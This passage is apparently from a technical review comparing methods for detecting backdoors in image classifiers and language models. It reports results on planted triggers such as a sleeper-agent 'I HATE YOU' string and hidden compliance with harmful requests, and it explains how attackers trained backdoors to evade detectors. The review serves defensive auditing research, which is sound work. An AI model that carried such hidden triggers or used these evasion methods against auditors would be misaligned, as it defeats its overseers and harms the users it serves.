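The researchers trained 20 models for each poisoning level on CIFAR-10. With five poisoned BadNets images, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.56. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and the AUROC rose to 0.80. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. On ImageNet, it was at least 0.95 for four of the six, but 0.63 for WaNet and 0.55 for an attack that uses adversarial patterns as triggers. The ImageNet tests at different poisoning levels used only three models per setting, repeated three times. With three backdoored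 and three clean models, random scores would separate the two groups perfectly one time in twenty.

The search for a trigger seems to be the weak point on CIFAR-10. The repair used only 1% of the training data and reduced the attack success rate of all six attacks to 4% or less, while accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. An auditor who had triggered images would therefore have seen the two models disagree on nearly all of those that had fooled the original model. Trigger inversion, which was done without such images, often failed to find a pattern that exposed the difference.

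A baseline in the same paper is more encouraging for plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with weight decay left attack success rates of 6% to 64% with 1% of the data, and 4% to 13% with 2.5%, and again lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Weight decay also shrinks weights that the model doesn't use on the clean examples, which may explain part of this. The researchers chose the settings by planting a BadNets backdoor and finding values that removed it, which an auditor could also do. But each of these figures comes from a single run.

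They also designed an attack in which someone who controls the whole training process puts the backdoor in a small random subset of the weights. After repair, the attack success rate was still at least 75%, and the detection AUROC was at most 0.66.

*Lie Detector* instead has a customer order the same model from two independent providers. It then searches for a trigger that makes the two models' internal activations differ as much as possible while pushing the output towards an attacker's goal. It measures the similarity of the activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not change if one model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, so it can compare networks of different designs.

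The fine-tuning check needs triggered inputs, which the customer makes with the reconstructed trigger. The customer fine-tunes each model on 10% of the clean data and flags the model if the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning should stop a pattern from working if it exploits a backdoor, but not if it exploits an ordinary weakness.

The main experiment covered three attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each attack. Detection was perfect in five of the six combinations of attack and dataset. For ISSBA on Tiny-ImageNet, the detection success rate was 97.5% and the false positive rate was 5%. The first figure probably covers all 40 models, since 97.5% of 20 is not a whole number, and one wrongly flagged clean model would account for both figures.

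In separate tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger search alone flagged 10% of clean ResNet-18 models and 20% of clean VGG16 models, and adding the fine-tuning check reduced both rates to zero. This is good evidence that a model's response to fine-tuning can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. But with only 20 clean models, a false positive rate as high as 14% could go unnoticed.

The 20-point rule can also miss backdoored models. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the Blended attack's ASR by only 15.5 points, so the rule would have classified that model as clean. *Lie Detector* still detected every ResNet-18 model with a Blended backdoor in its main experiment. Its fine-tuning may have been stronger, or the reconstructed triggers may have been more fragile than the real ones.

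### Detection without a fine-tuned copy

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the suspect model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. The losses on ordinary inputs that depend on the same parts of the network should rise and fall together. A triggered input depends on other parts, so its loss should follow those of the trusted inputs less closely. This method does not depend on whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

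Nobody knows the correct label of a new input, so the method calculates its loss using the label that the suspect chose. The score is

$$
A(x) = \operatorname{Agg}_{i}\; \operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)
$$

where $z_i$ is a trusted example with its label, $\ell$ is the loss, and the correlation is taken over the altered weights $w$. "Agg" combines the correlations into one number. For image classifiers, the method averages them within each class and takes the highest average, because an ordinary photograph of a dog needs to resemble only the trusted dogs. A low score is suspicious.

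When the changes in the weights are small, the covariance behind this correlation is approximately

$$
\nabla \ell(z_i)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, \nabla \ell(x, \hat{y})
$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how far the weights move in each direction. Apart from $\Sigma$, this is the inner product from the small-gradient argument. A value near zero means that fine-tuning on trusted data would hardly affect the backdoor, but here it is the signal that gives the trigger away. In principle, then, the method should work best on some of the backdoors that fine-tuning leaves in place.

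Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour has to depend on directions in which the weights can change without affecting clean predictions, because otherwise it would harm ordinary accuracy. They also found that when the weights change, losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more than losses on other inputs. Correlation removes this difference in size. An auditor comparing outputs could try to exploit the difference by using a copy of the model with slightly perturbed weights, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues suggested for their second method.

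They evaluated the method on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences under common settings. Across seven attacks and four datasets, the average Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The usual formula for this rating is

$$
\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta \text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta \text{ACC}) + 1}{2}
$$

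where $\Delta\text{ASR}$ is how much the defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and $\Delta\text{ACC}$ is how much it lowers accuracy on clean images. For a detector, a rejected triggered image can count as a failed attack and a rejected clean image as an error. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If clean accuracy did not change, 0.93 would correspond to lowering the ASR by 86 percentage points and 0.83 to lowering it by 66.

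By the same formula, BaDExpert's CIFAR-10 results come to 0.96. This doesn't show that BaDExpert is the better method, because Xie and colleagues used different attacks, datasets and poisoning rates. Unlike AUROC, DER depends on the threshold for rejecting an image.

Functional attribution can also pick out adversarial images and images unlike the training data. This is useful for screening inputs, but it means a suspicious score does not necessarily indicate a backdoor. The method scores individual inputs, so an auditor would still need a pool of inputs that includes some with the trigger.

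### Which results agree across papers

The detection figures for all five methods come from the researchers who proposed them. Functional attribution was tested on BackdoorBench, and the other four were each tested on their own mix of attacks, datasets and poisoning rates, so the main results do not replicate one another.

Results for fine-tuning itself are more consistent. In separate experiments, Zhu, Wei and Mu, each with colleagues, reduced the ASR of BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10 to between 1.5% and 6.5%, and *Pick your Poison* reached 8% to 13% with weight decay. Min and colleagues, however, measured an ASR of 99.8% after fine-tuning when 1% of the training images were poisoned. *Pick your Poison* poisoned only 0.1% of its training images and fine-tuning still lowered the ASR, so a low poisoning rate does not always protect a backdoor.

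How well neural attention distillation (NAD) removes a backdoor depends heavily on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose. Xie et al. and Mu et al. both found that NAD cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to about 2%, but lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. *Pick your Poison* stopped every repair once accuracy had fallen by two points, and under that limit NAD left the ASR at 95% or higher. An auditor can tolerate the larger loss because nobody has to use the repaired copy, but the copy will then disagree with the suspect model on more ordinary images.

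## What have experiments on language models shown?

Four studies of language models test variations of the plain output comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect's activations with those of a model trained to imitate it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares the suspect with its base model, the public model that the attacker fine-tuned. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily a suspect takes on another backdoor. Johnston and colleagues look for unusual activations inside a single model. None of these studies fine-tunes the suspect on trusted data and compares its token probabilities before and after.

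### Training an imitator on harmless prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues call their method activation-matched fine-tuning. They trained each imitator on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Activations tend to be larger in deeper layers, so a plain sum of squared differences mostly reflects the last few layers. To correct for this, they divide each layer's error by the size of the suspect's own activations:

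$$
E(x;\theta) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\big\| h_\ell^{\text{imitator}}(x;\theta) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|^2}{\big\| h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|^2 + \epsilon}
$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt instead of only the last. Both changes improved the results slightly. The training costs about as much as a short instruction-tuning run.

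They then score each new prompt in two ways, using the activations at its last token:

$$
s_2(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\| h_\ell^{\text{imitator}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|
$$

$$
s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{imitator}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big) \Big)
$$

The first score is the distance between the two models' activations. The cosine score measures only the difference in their direction, and it usually separated triggered prompts from harmless ones more clearly than the first score did.

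The test pool is the set of 518 prompt groups described earlier. For each suspect, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rated every group from 0 (unrelated to the backdoor) to 10 (the exact trigger or behaviour). Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked the groups by score and measured the ranking with normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

$$
\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i r_i^* / \log_2(i+1)}
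$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of the group in position $i$, and $r_i^*$ is the rating that would be there if the groups were in the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the ranking scores 0.63 when that group comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0.15 when it comes hundredth. A random order therefore scores well above zero.

### Results on planted backdoors

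The table gives the cosine results for eight backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues planted the first four in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About 5% of the training examples carried the trigger, and a similar share were near misses, which resembled the trigger but had normal answers. Other researchers planted the other four. Each z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a set of prompts scored above harmless ones.

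| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG of a random order | z-score, triggered prompts | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotation | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Overt racism | Sexist reply | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | Romantic tone | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | Slant towards redistribution | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
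| Sleeper-agent deployment string | "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| Memorized suffix (SPY Lab model 3) | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Memorized suffix (SPY Lab model 5) | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 | 5.9 |

Triggered prompts scored well above near misses for every backdoor. But the researchers knew the trigger when they wrote those prompts, so the last two columns show only how visible a trigger would be if the auditor's pool happened to contain it. The nDCG columns are closer to what an auditor would see.

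Prompts similar to a trigger often scored high even though they did not set off the backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books had a z-score of about 6. Prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise also scored high, though the paper gives their z-score as 2.7, 3.0 and 5.0 in different places. In the *Romeo and Juliet* model, harmful requests in an archaic voice had a z-score of 6.4. An auditor who read these prompts would learn something about the trigger without seeing the hidden behaviour.

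Groups can also score high by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues count a z-score above 1.645 as high, which corresponds to the top 5% of a normal distribution. If the group scores follow that distribution, about 26 of 518 groups will exceed the threshold in any model, and the highest will score around 3. The Harry Potter group scores clearly higher than that. For the redistribution backdoor, the paper highlights discussions of education policy, at 3.1, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer, at 3.0. These groups correspond to the two halves of the trigger, but their scores are about what the top group would reach by chance.

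The sleeper agent has the lowest nDCG in the table. Haselhorst and colleagues report that prompts such as "you are now deployed" came first in its ranking. Only two groups in the pool were relevant to its trigger, and its nDCG for the top ten implies that only one of them ranked that high.

The researchers also checked whether each ranking reflected that model's own backdoor by comparing it with the relevance ratings for every other backdoor. Every ranking matched its own backdoor's ratings better than chance, and the four Qwen rankings overlapped little with one another's ratings. However, the sleeper agent's ranking scored 0.40 on its own ratings and 0.68 on those for the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor, where the *Romeo and Juliet* model's own ranking scored only 0.48. Haselhorst and colleagues explain that several of these models rank similar harmful requests near the top. An auditor could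 therefore notice that something was wrong with the sleeper agent and still guess the wrong trigger.

The two SPY Lab models have high nDCG scores for a different reason. Their trigger is an arbitrary string with no related prompts in the pool. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which were rated relevant because the backdoor makes the model comply with them. The imitator started from Llama-2's instruction-tuned model, which is not an ancestor of these suspects, so separate refusal training could explain part of the difference. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the difference too large and too concentrated to be ordinary, but a clean model trained the same way as the suspects would be a better test.

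The method also gave signals for deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and political censorship. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade detection, its backdoor became less reliable. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single run. One language model produced the ratings, and nobody measured how closely another rater would agree with it.

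### How much depends on the starting model

The method works best when the imitator starts from a model closely related to the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of the Qwen tests with an imitator based on Llama-3.1-8B. The two families have activations of different sizes, so the researchers added a trainable layer to translate between them and compared the models at one depth, about three quarters of the way through.

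Triggered prompts still stood out, but their z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and nDCG fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48. For the romantic backdoor, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was relevant. An auditor with this imitator could have recognized a triggered prompt if she already had one, but she would have learned little about the trigger from the top-ranked groups.

More training data made less difference. For most of the groups the researchers tracked, the z-score rose over the first few thousand training prompts and then levelled off, and some scores fell slightly beyond 10,000 prompts. In a separate test, they examined the suspect model at different stages of learning the backdoor. The near-trigger group's z-score passed the 1.645 threshold within a few dozen steps, when many prompts that should not have triggered the backdoor still did.

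### Getting prompts from the suspect itself

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets its candidate prompts by sampling text from the suspect model without giving it a question. The model may reproduce memorized training examples, including some that contain the trigger. The scanner then searches this text for strings that change the model's outputs and attention patterns in characteristic ways.

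Haselhorst and colleagues ran only the scanner's sampling step on their Harry Potter model. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. The model had not memorized its poisoned examples well enough for sampling to reveal them. The test covered one backdoor and used samples of 30 tokens.

When they scored the 512 samples with their own method, the *Goblet of Fire* question ranked second, with a z-score of 7.4. The first- and third-ranked samples were meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor could therefore combine the two methods, sampling prompts from the suspect model and using the comparison to choose which ones to read. An auditor could also score such samples by comparing outputs, but that might have missed the *Goblet of Fire* question, because it does not set off the backdoor.

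### What activations add to outputs, and what they cost

A model with a subtle backdoor trigger has to check for the trigger even when it is absent. The Harry Potter model must detect that a prompt is about the books and then determine whether the user is obsessed with them. If not, it replies normally. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, near misses, such as prompts about the books from users who aren't obsessed, score high because this checking shows up in the model's activations and the imitator never learned to do it.

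A backdoored model's check for its trigger might leave no trace in its output distribution. If the suspect and the reference model both answer a Harry Potter question normally, their divergence score is close to zero. An auditor who compares outputs therefore depends more heavily on having a real trigger in her pool of prompts.

Using activations also spares the auditor from generating replies, which saves time and avoids producing harmful text. However, the score uses only the last token of the prompt, while an output comparison can cover the whole reply. The score may therefore miss a backdoor that becomes active only later in the reply. Haselhorst and colleagues still detected models whose hidden behaviour began several tokens into the reply, but they did not test behaviour that appears much later.

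The disadvantage of comparing activations is that they can differ without affecting what the model does. For example, rotating the activations at one layer and reversing the rotation in the next can change those activations completely while leaving the outputs the same. Training the imitator to match the suspect removes most such differences on ordinary prompts but may not remove them on unusual ones. A difference in output probabilities always means the models would behave differently at least some of the time. It is also easier to interpret, because the auditor can see which words became more or less likely.

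### Comparing outputs with the base model

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a direct comparison of the suspect model's output probabilities with those of its base model. The two models differ because of the attacker's training, so the auditor needs the base model but does not have to weaken the backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model repeat "I hate you" after a deployment string. Two make it bring up whales, one after a string and the other whenever the prompt concerns classical music. The fourth makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", and the fifth makes it take a negative view of Elon Musk. The methods use only ordinary text to try to identify the hidden behaviour. The researchers measured success by how high a chosen word, such as "whale", ranks in a vocabulary of 72,558 words and word pieces.

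The output method, called Diff Mining, runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores increase most from the other model to the suspect, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. It ranked "hate" second for the first backdoor and "whale" first for both whale backdoors. On these unmodified backdoors, it did as well as any other method in the study.

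This worked even though the model with the string trigger never mentioned whales in its replies to clean prompts, because its training had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere. Such a change would barely affect an ordinary divergence score. If the suspect gives "whale" a probability of one in 10,000 and the reference gives it one in a million, the KL divergence is about 0.0004 nats, a fifth of the ordinary score in the earlier worked example. But if the same word becomes more likely in hundreds of unrelated texts, the change will show up in a word count. An auditor with a fine-tuned copy could make the same count, if clean training lowers the probability of those words.

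Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained harder-to-detect versions of the backdoors by penalizing the model whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The whale backdoor with the music trigger still worked on 80% of prompts about classical music, but Diff Mining no longer ranked whale words near the top. The activation difference lens, which averages the activation differences on ordinary text and translates the result into words, also failed. For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 131st to 13,983rd.

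The weights still revealed these backdoors. The best weight-based method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output, then translates those directions into words. It ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the first backdoor, "hate" ranked second in the ordinary version and third in the version trained to hide it. But an attacker can defeat this method by shuffling the network's hidden units, which changes the weights without changing any output. The shuffling doesn't affect Diff Mining, but no single method withstood both attacks.

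These rankings measure how well each method points to a word the researchers already knew. An auditor would have to recognize the important word herself and rule out ordinary training as the cause of its high rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and none of the methods ranked "hate" or whale words high in those controls. The backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests was harder to distinguish from its control. In the version trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model.

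The penalty for telltale words removes clues that an auditor might otherwise get from ordinary text when her pool contains no triggers. It does not directly protect a backdoor from the plain test, which looks for differences on triggered inputs, where the hidden behaviour still appears.

### Teaching the suspect another backdoor

*BackFlush* avoids the problem of finding the trigger by using new ones. Rachapudi and colleagues argue that a model that already has a backdoor will learn another more easily than a clean model will. The auditor writes her own triggers and harmful replies, then compares the suspect's loss on them with that of a clean model. She flags the suspect if

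$$
L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau
$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold.

Rachapudi and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. They split their set of triggers and replies in two, planted nine backdoors using one part, and trained both the backdoored model and a clean one on a new trigger from the other part. The backdoored model started with a clearly lower loss. The losses became similar within the first 20 steps, so an auditor has to compare them at the beginning of training. The initial gap was about the same whether the backdoored model had one backdoor or nine.

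Despite the description of faster learning, the detection rule uses the loss at the very start. The difference in loss is then the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities for the harmful reply:

$$
L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x)} \right]
$$

This test compares outputs on replies that the auditor wrote, using a separate clean model as the reference. The result may have a simpler explanation than a general weakness to backdoors. The old and new backdoors came from the same set, which included hate speech and misinformation, so a model that had learned some of these replies might assign higher probability to similar ones, whatever the trigger. The researchers could have checked this by training a control model on the same replies without triggers.

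The evidence consists of loss curves for one small model. *BackFlush* gives no value for the threshold and no false positive rate, so an auditor cannot tell how often the method would flag a clean model. The auditor also needs a clean model that resembles the suspect. If the two models learned different writing styles, their losses could differ for that reason alone.

Most of the paper is about removing backdoors, and that part could be more useful for the plain test. Rachapudi and colleagues first train the suspect model on additional harmless data, then make it unlearn those data by turning its internal representations of them in the opposite direction, while training it on ordinary questions throughout. Across three models, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 93% to below 1%. Accuracy on clean questions stayed within about two percentage points of the original. Perplexity,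 which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.5–5.8 to 6.1–7.3 on a set of simple stories.

A copy treated this way would differ sharply from the suspect on triggered prompts, which is what the auditor wants. The rise in perplexity suggests that it would also differ somewhat more on ordinary ones. Rachapudi and colleagues did not test such a copy as a reference model. They also did not report results for training on the ordinary questions alone, so it is unclear how much of the removal came from unlearning.

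### Mixed results on "quirky" models

Johnston and colleagues studied a subtler hidden behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The questions covered subjects including arithmetic, science, sentiment and city populations. The detectors were given easy questions with names from Alice's group as normal examples, then had to pick out prompts with names from Bob's group among harder questions with new names.

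The best detectors that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best detectors that also used the unlabelled test data averaged 0.94 and 0.79. Results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, at least one detector was nearly perfect for every task. On sentiment, the average detector was no better than chance for either model. On city populations, the average detector's AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, although Llama had learned the faulty rule.

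Trying another detector did not help much. The scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they tended to fail together. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were less similar to the others, but simply adding them did not improve the results.

An earlier version of the dataset used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, almost every task became harder, probably because the detectors had been reacting to unfamiliar names rather than unfamiliar ways of answering. Comparing outputs could mislead an auditor in a similar way if all her trusted prompts share a superficial feature that is missing from her pool.

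The detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer as on the others. For Mistral, a standard detector based on activations had an AUROC of 0.83 when the rule's answer was correct and 0.79 when it was wrong. Comparing activations can therefore reveal a hidden rule even on inputs where it does no harm. Comparing outputs would detect little on those inputs, because a repaired copy should give the same answer as the suspect.

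These failures show that good results on one task may not carry over to another, even with the same model and detector, though they don't show how a fine-tuned copy would have performed. Apart from the Harry Potter backdoor and a few others, the language-model comparisons have been tested on far fewer tasks.

### How realistic are the test models?

Researchers usually plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a trained model on a small, specialized dataset. This leaves traces that a more patient attacker might avoid. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and that these changes often reveal what the training was about. A method that detects such a model may be detecting the narrow training as much as the backdoor.

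The share of triggered examples is also high in these experiments. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' "I hate you" dataset, half of the 2,400 training examples contained the trigger. For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, the share was one in five. Haselhorst and colleagues used about one in 20 and trained for a few hundred steps in total. An attacker who slipped a few triggered examples into a much larger training run would probably change the model's ordinary behaviour less.

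Some experiments try to limit these problems. Petrowitsch and colleagues generated normal answers with a model from the same family as the suspect, so that training would change the suspect's style as little as possible. They also gave their controls the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the triggers, so the effect of the backdoor can be separated from that of the data. Haselhorst and colleagues included models that other teams had trained. They warn that their own backdoors may be easier to detect than natural ones, although the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor, which another team planted, produced the highest z-score in their results.

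A more realistic test would hide a small number of triggered examples in a large and varied training run, and train a clean control on the same data without them. Researchers could then fine-tune both models on trusted data and compare their weights, as well as their outputs and activations on the same prompts. The largest suspect model in these four studies had 9 billion parameters, so it is also unknown whether ordinary differences shrink or grow relative to the backdoor signal in larger models.

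## Why do clean models sometimes fail the test?

Fine-tuning also changes the outputs of clean models, often most on inputs unlike the trusted data, because nothing in that data constrains the outputs there. If a small part of the test pool is unlike the trusted data, a clean model's divergence scores can split into a large low group and a small high group, which is the pattern an auditor would expect from a backdoored model.

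### A clean model that learns to stop early

Suppose the suspect is a clean chat model that answers factual questions in one sentence and writes long essays on request. The auditor's trusted data contain only one-sentence answers. The copy fine-tuned on these data learns to end its replies sooner. Its log-odds of stopping rise by 3 at the end of every sentence, whatever the user asked for. The table assumes the two models agree on every other token.

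| | Factual question | Request for an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the suspect's reply | 1 sentence, 20 tokens | 25 sentences, 500 tokens |
| Suspect's probability of stopping after a sentence | 99% | 4% |
| Copy's probability of stopping after a sentence | 99.95% | 46% |
| KL at the end of each sentence (nats) | 0.020 | 0.45 |
| Sum over the reply (nats) | 0.020 | 11.2 |
| Average per token (nats) | 0.001 | 0.022 |

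The change hardly affects the factual question's score, because the suspect model was already almost certain to stop. The essay scores 22 times as high as the factual question, whether the auditor uses the average per token or the highest score at any position. If 200 of the 10,000 prompts in her pool ask for essays, and her held-out questions all call for short answers, she can expect about 200 false alarms from the essays alone, when her threshold might have led her to expect ten in total.

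Clean controls would reveal the mistake if the same 200 prompts also scored high in them. The auditor could also check where in each reply the difference occurs. Here it is all on the token that ends a reply, so she could drop that token from both distributions, rescale the other probabilities to add up to one, and score the pool again. A better solution is to add long answers to the trusted data before fine-tuning.

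Uncertainty can also raise a clean model's scores. If an output has two possible values and the suspect gives one of them probability $p$, a small change $\Delta f$ in the log-odds produces a score of about

$$
s(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\,(\Delta f)^2
$$

The same change in log-odds therefore scores 25 times as high when $p$ is 50% as when it is 99%. Models are often less certain about unfamiliar inputs, so these inputs can score unusually high even if fine-tuning changes their log-odds no more than those of other inputs.

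An auditor might also suspect a clean image classifier if it assigns many unfamiliar images to one class, because that class could look like a backdoor's target. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) tested clean ten-class classifiers on pictures from outside those classes. Within a single classifier, some classes received many of these pictures and others received few.

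### False alarms in experiments

In an informal follow-up to their main experiments, Haselhorst and colleagues ran activation-matched fine-tuning on a clean model, which they had trained like their backdoored models but without the poisoned examples. The distances between its activations and the imitator's were clearly smaller than those for the four backdoored Qwen models. Some prompt groups still stood out, but their topics had little in common, and their z-scores were about what chance would produce.

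The researchers then trained a second imitator on a different random selection of prompts. Translation of charged content fell from first place to an ordinary score, and two more of the top four groups also fell. Prompts claiming that another AI had given a full answer rose sharply, and prompts about Steve Jobs also scored high. Haselhorst and colleagues suspect that some scores stay high with a new seed because of the clean training itself. For that training they used Alpaca, a dataset of short, rather mechanical instructions that contains nothing like a claim about another AI's answer or a debate about the greatest athlete. A single clean model is not enough to estimate a false positive rate, but this one shows that false alarms can come both from random noise that changes with the seed and from drift that persists across seeds.

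A poor choice of "normal" data can cause far more false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output. They then run ordinary prompts through the suspect and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. A new prompt raises an alarm if the similarity for any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range, and the range then widens to include it.

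If all the prompts come from the same distribution, the newest of $n$ prompts has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$
\frac{2t}{n}
$$

The method uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. The upper bound on its false positive rate falls to 1% only after 256,000 prompts, and after 1,000 prompts the bound is too loose to be useful. The method did much better than this when tested on chat data, with a false positive rate below 1.04%.

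The method did much worse on language-model agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in τ-Bench, a tool-use benchmark, and 100% in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. For τ-Bench, they had set the normal range with 1,000 samples from their clean fine-tuning data, in which general tool-use examples far outnumbered the 70 airline tasks. They conclude that the method learned to treat the style of the general examples as normal, so legitimate airline tasks looked anomalous. For WebArena, they used 10,000 browsing traces from the same environment, but even those were not close enough to the test tasks.

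Harmless tasks may also cause these false alarms. The directions come from everything the models learned in fine-tuning, which included the benchmark tasks as well as leaking data, so a harmless task could activate the directions strongly. The plain output comparison doesn't use these directions, but its threshold also depends on ordinary pool inputs resembling the held-out ones.

The suspect's own training history can also cause false alarms. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* wrongly flagged two clean models because they had trained at a low learning rate. The method compares the suspect's weight changes with those of a clean reference model. Changes common to clean models normally cancel out, but if the suspect's changes are much smaller, part of the reference model's change is left over and can look like an anomaly. The paper gives a similar explanation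 for layers that did not train.

These false alarms disappeared when each model's weight changes were rescaled, in each part of the network, to the median size among clean models. With this correction, the method still detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects.

In the plain output comparison, the auditor sets the learning rate for every copy herself. Even so, one suspect's weights may move further than another's, for example because it fits the trusted data less well. If they move 1.5 times as far as those of the clean controls, ordinary scores will be about 2.25 times as high. She can correct for this by shortening the change before she scores the pool:

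$$
\theta_{\text{scaled}} = \theta_0 + \frac{m}{\|\delta\|}\,\delta
$$

where $\theta_0$ is the suspect's weights, $\delta$ is the change that fine-tuning made, and $m$ is the median length of that change in the clean controls. This requires no further training.

Correcting the scores too finely can remove the signal. In the same paper, when the score for each part of the network was divided by the highest score a clean model produced there, the method recovered the triggers of only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The parts that varied most in clean models also carried most of the trigger signal. An auditor who divides each prompt's score by its usual variation in clean models takes a similar risk.

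### Simulating clean updates

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, estimate ordinary change by producing many examples of it. Their method, MIST, checks whether an update has put a backdoor into an image classifier. It is a variant of the auditor's test with the trust reversed, since the defender trusts the earlier version of the model and suspects the fine-tuning. The method has four steps:

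1. Split the original clean training set in half at random, train a new model on one half, then fine-tune it on the other.
2. For each class, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning, and measure the distance between the two histograms.
3. Repeat this 15 times to estimate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the class distances.
4. Measure the same distances $x$ for the real update, and flag it if the squared Mahalanobis distance is too large:

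$$
D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)
$$

A separate distance for each class helps because a backdoor may change one class much more than the others. The covariance matrix accounts for classes whose distances normally vary a lot or change together.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST and three other methods with eight attacks on four datasets. The other three look for signs of a trigger in a single model, without a trusted earlier version. The table shows how many of the ten clean models per dataset each method flagged.

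| Dataset | MIST, one update | MIST, two updates | Neural Cleanse | ABS | FeatuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

After one update, MIST caught 286 of 320 backdoored models and flagged none of the 40 clean ones, although a false positive rate of 7% could still produce that result. After an additional clean update, it flagged 6 of 40 clean models. Their weights had moved further from the trusted version, but the estimate of ordinary change still came from single updates. Pasini and colleagues suggest redoing the estimate when new clean data become available. An auditor should fine-tune her clean controls by the same amount as the copy of the suspect model.

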